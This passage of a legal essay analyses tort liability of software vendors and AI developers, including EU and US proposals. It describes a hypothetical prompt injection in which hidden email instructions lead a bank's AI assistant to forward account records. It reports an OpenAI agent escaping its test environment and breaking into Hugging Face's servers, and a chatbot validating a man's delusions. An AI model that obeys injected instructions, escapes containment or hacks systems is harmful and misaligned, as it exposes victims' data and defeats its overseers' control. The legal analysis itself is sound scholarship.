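Musser agrees that liability needs a limit, but thinks most reformers have chosen the wrong one. Like Rustad and Koenig, they would make vendors liable for vulnerabilities but not for other bugs. He compares two incidents that each caused losses of around $10 billion. In 2017, hackers working for Russia inserted the NotPetya malware into accounting software from a Ukrainian company, Linkos Group, which could hardly have stopped them. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world with a faulty update that it had apparently rushed out without proper testing. Most proposals would expose Linkos Group to liability but not CrowdStrike, because no hacker exploited CrowdStrike's mistake.

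The line between bugs and vulnerabilities is also unclear. Some bugs become vulnerabilities only in certain configurations, or only after somebody works out how to exploit them. Patches also complicate causation. Intel fixed a vulnerability in some of its processors with a patch that slowed them by up to half, and it is debatable whether the vulnerability caused the slowdown. Customers sued, but the court dismissed their negligence claims under the economic loss rule.

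Musser's legal objection is that it would be odd to make a software vendor liable for a financial loss caused by a hacker when the vendor is not liable for carelessly causing the same loss directly. In 1970, in *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue*, a federal appeals court held a landlord liable for an assault on a tenant after the landlord had stopped employing a doorman despite knowing of earlier attacks. But in that case the court could assume that the landlord would also have been liable for carelessly injuring the tenant directly. Making vendors liable only for losses caused by hackers could also hurt customers. A vendor facing a deadline to fix a vulnerability would have a reason to rush out a patch even if it might break customers' systems, since it would be liable for the vulnerability but not for the damage the patch did.

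These are good reasons not to exclude ordinary bugs, but they are weaker when the harm is stolen data. A faulty update can shut down a hospital without any hacker, but identity theft requires a thief. Musser concedes in a footnote that breaches of confidentiality come mainly from vulnerabilities. Rustad and Koenig's limit is therefore less arbitrary than he suggests for the kind of harm the cardholder suffered.

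He would instead limit who can sue. A developer would owe a duty only to people in "near-privity", meaning its customers and a few others close to the contract. His model is professional malpractice, where clients can recover purely financial loss despite having a contract. Lawyers and software developers can both promise careful work but not a result, and most clients cannot judge whether the work was careful. Courts would therefore ask, usually with the help of expert witnesses, whether the developer had shown the skill normal in its profession, and they would treat disclaimers with suspicion.

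Outsiders could sue only if they belonged to a limited group that the work was meant to benefit and lost money by relying on it in a transaction that the professional intended to influence. Open-source developers would generally avoid liability because they have no customers.

Under this scheme, CardSystems might have been able to sue Microsoft for careless coding, but the cardholder could not. Musser argues that this would preserve much of the deterrent, because a breached business bears far larger costs than any one consumer, $4.88 million on average by one estimate. That may be true, but it would not compensate the cardholder. Software makers would still owe their customers Rustad and Koenig's duty of reasonable care, which would extend to ordinary bugs, but strangers would lose most of the protection the proposal gave them.

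Even this narrower duty has problems. Musser admits that a vendor with millions of customers could still go bankrupt. Also, malpractice law developed for individual members of licensed professions, but most programmers are salaried employees who need no licence. Some scholars suggest that malpractice insurance or special business structures could deal with this, but Musser is deeply sceptical.

### What governments did

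American regulators have acted against some companies without waiting for the courts. In 2002 the Federal Trade Commission challenged Microsoft over inaccurate statements about the security of its Passport service, and Microsoft agreed to twenty years of monitoring. Scott thought the commission could go further and treat the sale of insecure software as an unfair practice. Such action can change a company's behaviour, but it generally does not compensate the victims.

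The Biden administration called for legislation on vendor liability in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. *Cybersecurity's Third Rail* (Dempsey, 2023) identifies three elements of the proposed law: a ban on vendors disclaiming liability by contract, a standard of care, and a safe harbour for companies that took reasonable measures. These would answer the objections about licences and uncertainty, but they would not remove the economic loss rule. Nothing had come of the plan by November 2025, when Musser wrote that the Trump administration had shown no particular interest in it. In June 2025 the administration had revoked much of a Biden order on the security practices of federal contractors.

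The European Union has gone further. Its Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's annual sales, whichever is greater. Victims can seek compensation under a separate law, the 2024 Product Liability Directive. As adopted, it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

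The directive's rule on crime is close to what Rustad and Koenig wanted. Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim even if a third party contributed to the damage; the preamble's example is someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. A court may reduce the compensation if the victim negligently failed to install an update.

But the directive covers only death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, so it excludes purely financial loss. The cardholder could claim against the manufacturer if hackers exploited defective software to wipe the family photographs from her computer, but the directive would not entitle her to anything for the money and time she spent clearing her name after hackers copied her card number from a server at CardSystems.

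## Does the reasoning reach developers whose AI models enable harm?

An AI model is software, so its developer can leave in it the kind of security hole that Rustad and Koenig had in mind in 2005. But a model can also help a criminal when nothing is wrong with it. And an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can do damage that no criminal intended. The argument for making the developer pay differs in each case.

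Writers on AI liability use the idea of negligent enablement without crediting Rustad and Koenig. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, ask when courts will hold a developer liable for "negligently enabling" a bad actor, and Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, goes through the elements of negligence. Neither essay names the 2005 article. RAND's 2024 report on tort liability covers developers whose models "inflict, or are used to inflict, large-scale harm". Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also discusses developers who negligently enable crimes, but bases the duty on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* and a Florida decision about stolen anthrax.

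### A criminal exploits a flaw in an AI product

Suppose a bank installs an AI assistant that reads customers' emails, and a thief sends it an email with hidden instructions to forward other people's account records. The 2005 theory applies almost unchanged. The developer is the vendor, the assistant's weakness is the vulnerability, and the customers, like the CardSystems cardholder, are strangers to the developer. They would face the same difficulties she did with financial loss and proof. The developer might argue that the malicious instructions were unforeseeable, but Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger.

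Carelessness would be harder to judge here than in a case about a buffer overflow. Ramakrishnan quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. A successful attack therefore proves little by itself about the developer's care. The customers would have a stronger case if they showed that the developer let the assistant send records without a human's approval.

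The reasoning only partly fits the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. The hackers hijacked an AI tool, but the security executive Ori Segal identified it in *The Jerusalem Post* as one of Binance's own. If so, Binance was in the position of both the software vendor and the hacked company, CardSystems, and its customers could sue it without courts recognising a new duty towards strangers. They would still have to show that a careless flaw in the tool let the hackers in. Binance also described sham job interviews in its investigation, so the hackers may have relied on deceiving people as well.

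AI may also make ordinary software vendors easier to sue. Anthropic says that one of its models found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If such a search is cheap, the burden of taking precautions in the Hand formula falls, and a vendor that releases a program without searching it this way looks more careless than it would have in 2005.

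### A criminal uses a sound model as a tool

Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a general-purpose AI system without carefully checking how people could misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, someone uses the system to develop a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and the worm causes millions of dollars of property damage. The person could not have done this without the system, or with a version that had proper safeguards. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that the company is liable under existing law.

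Rustad and Koenig's theory must be extended to cover developers whose AI models enable harm. A software vendor can repair a buffer overflow without taking anything away from honest customers, but an AI model uses largely the same skill to write worms as to write ordinary programs, and customers pay for that skill. The victims' complaint is that the company released a dangerous capability with too little protection.

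The victims start in a stronger position than the cardholder on injury and duty, because the worm damaged property. If it had only copied card numbers, the economic loss rule would again be an obstacle, although Choi describes data breach cases as a notable exception to it. Courts also hesitate when somebody else's crime is the immediate cause of the harm, but they make an exception for a defendant who actively increased the danger. The victims would argue that the company did this by releasing the system.

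The developer would compare itself to a gun maker. Gun makers can foresee that some buyers will shoot people, yet some courts have refused to hold them liable, partly because they thought such liability was socially undesirable or hard to administer. States have differed on this, and van der Merwe and colleagues think they could differ over AI too. Congress also gave the gun industry broad immunity in 2005, with an exception for negligent entrustment. AI developers have no equivalent immunity. They may try to rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what users post, but it may not apply because a model generates its own output.

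The comparison with guns is weaker when a developer runs the model on its own servers. A gun maker loses control of its product once it is sold, whereas the developer can watch for suspicious requests, check identities and cut off a user. That control makes the developer more like the mall owner in the premises liability cases than Rustad and Koenig's vendors were. The developer may also learn what a particular user is planning. In *Tarasoff*, a California case, the court held that therapists may have to protect people whom their patients threaten. LawAI, a legal research institute, says it is largely unresolved what happens when a user reveals such a threat to a chatbot instead.

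Victims of misuse have begun to sue. The law firm Lieff Cabraser is suing xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, on behalf of people including "Jane Doe 4". She alleges that someone used Grok to make sexually explicit images of her as a child, and that xAI stayed silent when the police came looking for him. Her case shows the limits of the worm example, because courts often reject claims for emotional harm without physical injury.

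Breach is easy to establish in the worm example because the company did so little. If it had tested the system and trained it to refuse dangerous requests, the court would have to decide how much care was enough. Choi sees some hope of agreement on standards, since there are few developers and they use similar methods. But because practices are changing so quickly, he also suggests judging developers by the custom of their profession, as courts judge doctors. That would give up the advantage Rustad and Koenig took from *The T.J. Hooper*, where the court was willing to find a whole industry careless.

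The company could also argue that the worm's author was a superseding cause, but developers themselves have published much of the evidence that such crimes are foreseeable. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one model had reached that point. Anthropic delayed the public release of a model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. A developer that has issued such warnings would have difficulty arguing that a computer worm was unforeseeable. Even so, judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

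Cause in fact is probably the hardest element to prove, and the example assumes it. Real victims might never learn that the criminal used AI, let alone which model. They would have to show that he would have failed without that model, which becomes harder as other models acquire the same abilities. They would also have to link the damage to the missing safeguards, because the company's carelessness made no difference if he would have got around reasonable safeguards anyway.

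Ramakrishnan expects courts to relax the burden of proof. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. The inference is reasonable if only one available model could have produced the worm, but much weaker if the criminal could have chosen from ten capable models.

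Open-weight release makes proof even harder. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. The careless act would be the decision to publish, but the plaintiff would have no server logs to prove that the criminal used the developer's model. Developers may therefore be safer from lawsuits when they publish the weights, even though this form of release is riskier. Still, a court could not treat every open release as careless, because outside researchers need the weights for some safety research.

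A developer has less excuse if someone steals a model it chose not to release. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a case Ramakrishnan cites, the Florida Supreme Court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal misuse.

### An AI agent does the harm itself

Van der Merwe and colleagues also imagine a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. No criminal comes between the developer and the victims, so this case is closer to ordinary negligence and relies little on Rustad and Koenig's reasoning. The developer might argue that the model's behaviour was itself a superseding cause. Choi finds this unpersuasive, because the developer only has to have foreseen the general nature of the harm, not exactly how it would happen. Since January 2026 a California statute has also barred defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously,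 though the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says its agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI therefore accepts that its AI did the hacking. The disputes are about what the company should have foreseen and whether it broke the law.

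Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California state court in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission. The group cites the new statute to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. It also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

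California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing its models, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI responded that the state seemed to be singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

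Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026, and neither is a good test of negligence. The nonprofit sued under a law that requires proof of knowledge. The state's accusations sound like negligence, but its legal claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and it seeks penalties and court orders rather than compensation for Hugging Face.

If Hugging Face itself sued for negligence, it might face the economic loss rule, since its losses from investigating and repairing a break-in would be mostly financial. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to some financial losses when an AI agent does something that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone. Under these rules, someone whose savings an agent stole could sue its developer, but the victim of a human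 thief who had used AI might still recover nothing from the developer.

Some lawsuits fall between misuse and an agent's own wrongdoing. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot validated a psychotic man's belief that his mother was conspiring against him, after which he killed her. The man committed the killing, but the complaint is about the chatbot's behaviour. The leading early ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, came in a suit over a teenager's suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case and treated the chatbot as a product, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Because that case also concerned a chatbot's behaviour, the ruling offers little guidance on criminals who misuse a sound model.

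### Negligence or strict liability?

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the main basis for developers' liability because it lets courts consider benefits to other people. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Strict liability applies even to careful defendants, so the developer would have to pay for the harm. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit will withhold useful abilities.

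In the Hand formula, the burden of a precaution therefore includes what honest users lose. Suppose a filter costs $1 million, prevents $5 million of expected harm and blocks legitimate work worth $10 million. The burden is $11 million, so the developer isn't negligent for leaving the filter out. A court that counted only the developer's own $1 million would find the developer negligent.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for strict liability. In passages that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil says that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so no court could name the precaution the developer should have taken. He also thinks victims will struggle to prove that a lack of testing caused their injuries. He would have the government subsidise the benefits of AI directly to preserve them.

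Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with an uncontrollable danger can itself be negligent. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court took a similar view of selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan adds that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from blocking a useful request, because each refusal would still reduce its liability. Weil's argument is more convincing for agents, which the developer designs and can test, than for misuse, where the developer would have to pay for its users' choices. Courts have also generally refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who merely sell dangerous things.

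Ramakrishnan also claims that negligence works better when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. He imagines a company with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. The table adds expected losses to his figures and assumes that the company can pay no more than its assets.

| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining risk | Company's expected payout if liable | Expected harm |
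|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the basic measures are cheapest for the company, at $60 million including the expected payout. Negligence improves on this if courts excuse a company that takes the advanced measures, because it then pays only $50 million. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive measures, which cost another $150 million and prevent $800 million of expected harm. If courts require those too, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it is still better off with the basic measures. On Ramakrishnan's own numbers, then, negligence has an advantage only if courts require less than the Hand formula does.

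Ramakrishnan also worries that liability discourages developers from investigating risks. Test results can help plaintiffs prove causation, and evidence that a developer knew of a danger can lead to punitive damages. Rustad and Koenig's "should have known" standard removes part of the incentive to stay ignorant, but a victim may be unable to show what tests that nobody ran would have found. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, listed strict liability as one possible remedy. By 2026, Ramakrishnan thought it might make matters worse, and he concluded that government or independent experts must check that developers investigate.

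### What legislators proposed

The AI LEAD Act of 2025, a US Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue AI developers, based on product liability. It suits the case of the bank's hijacked assistant better than that of the worm, whose victims would have to argue that missing safeguards made the system defective. Product liability also normally requires a sale or distribution, so a law based on it might not cover an agent that escapes from a developer's own tests. Another federal proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would make developers guard against "foreseeable harm to users", but the worm's victims were not users.

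California's legislature came closer to Rustad and Koenig's idea in a 2024 bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. As Choi quotes it, the bill referred to a duty of reasonable care to avoid models that pose an unreasonable risk of "causing or materially enabling a critical harm". "Causing" covers an agent that attacks by itself, and "materially enabling" covers a model that helps a criminal. The word "materially" would presumably have excluded trivial help, but it is unclear whether an excellent programming lesson would have counted as material.

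In 2025 California required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Those documents could give future plaintiffs evidence of what a developer foresaw and which precautions it thought reasonable.
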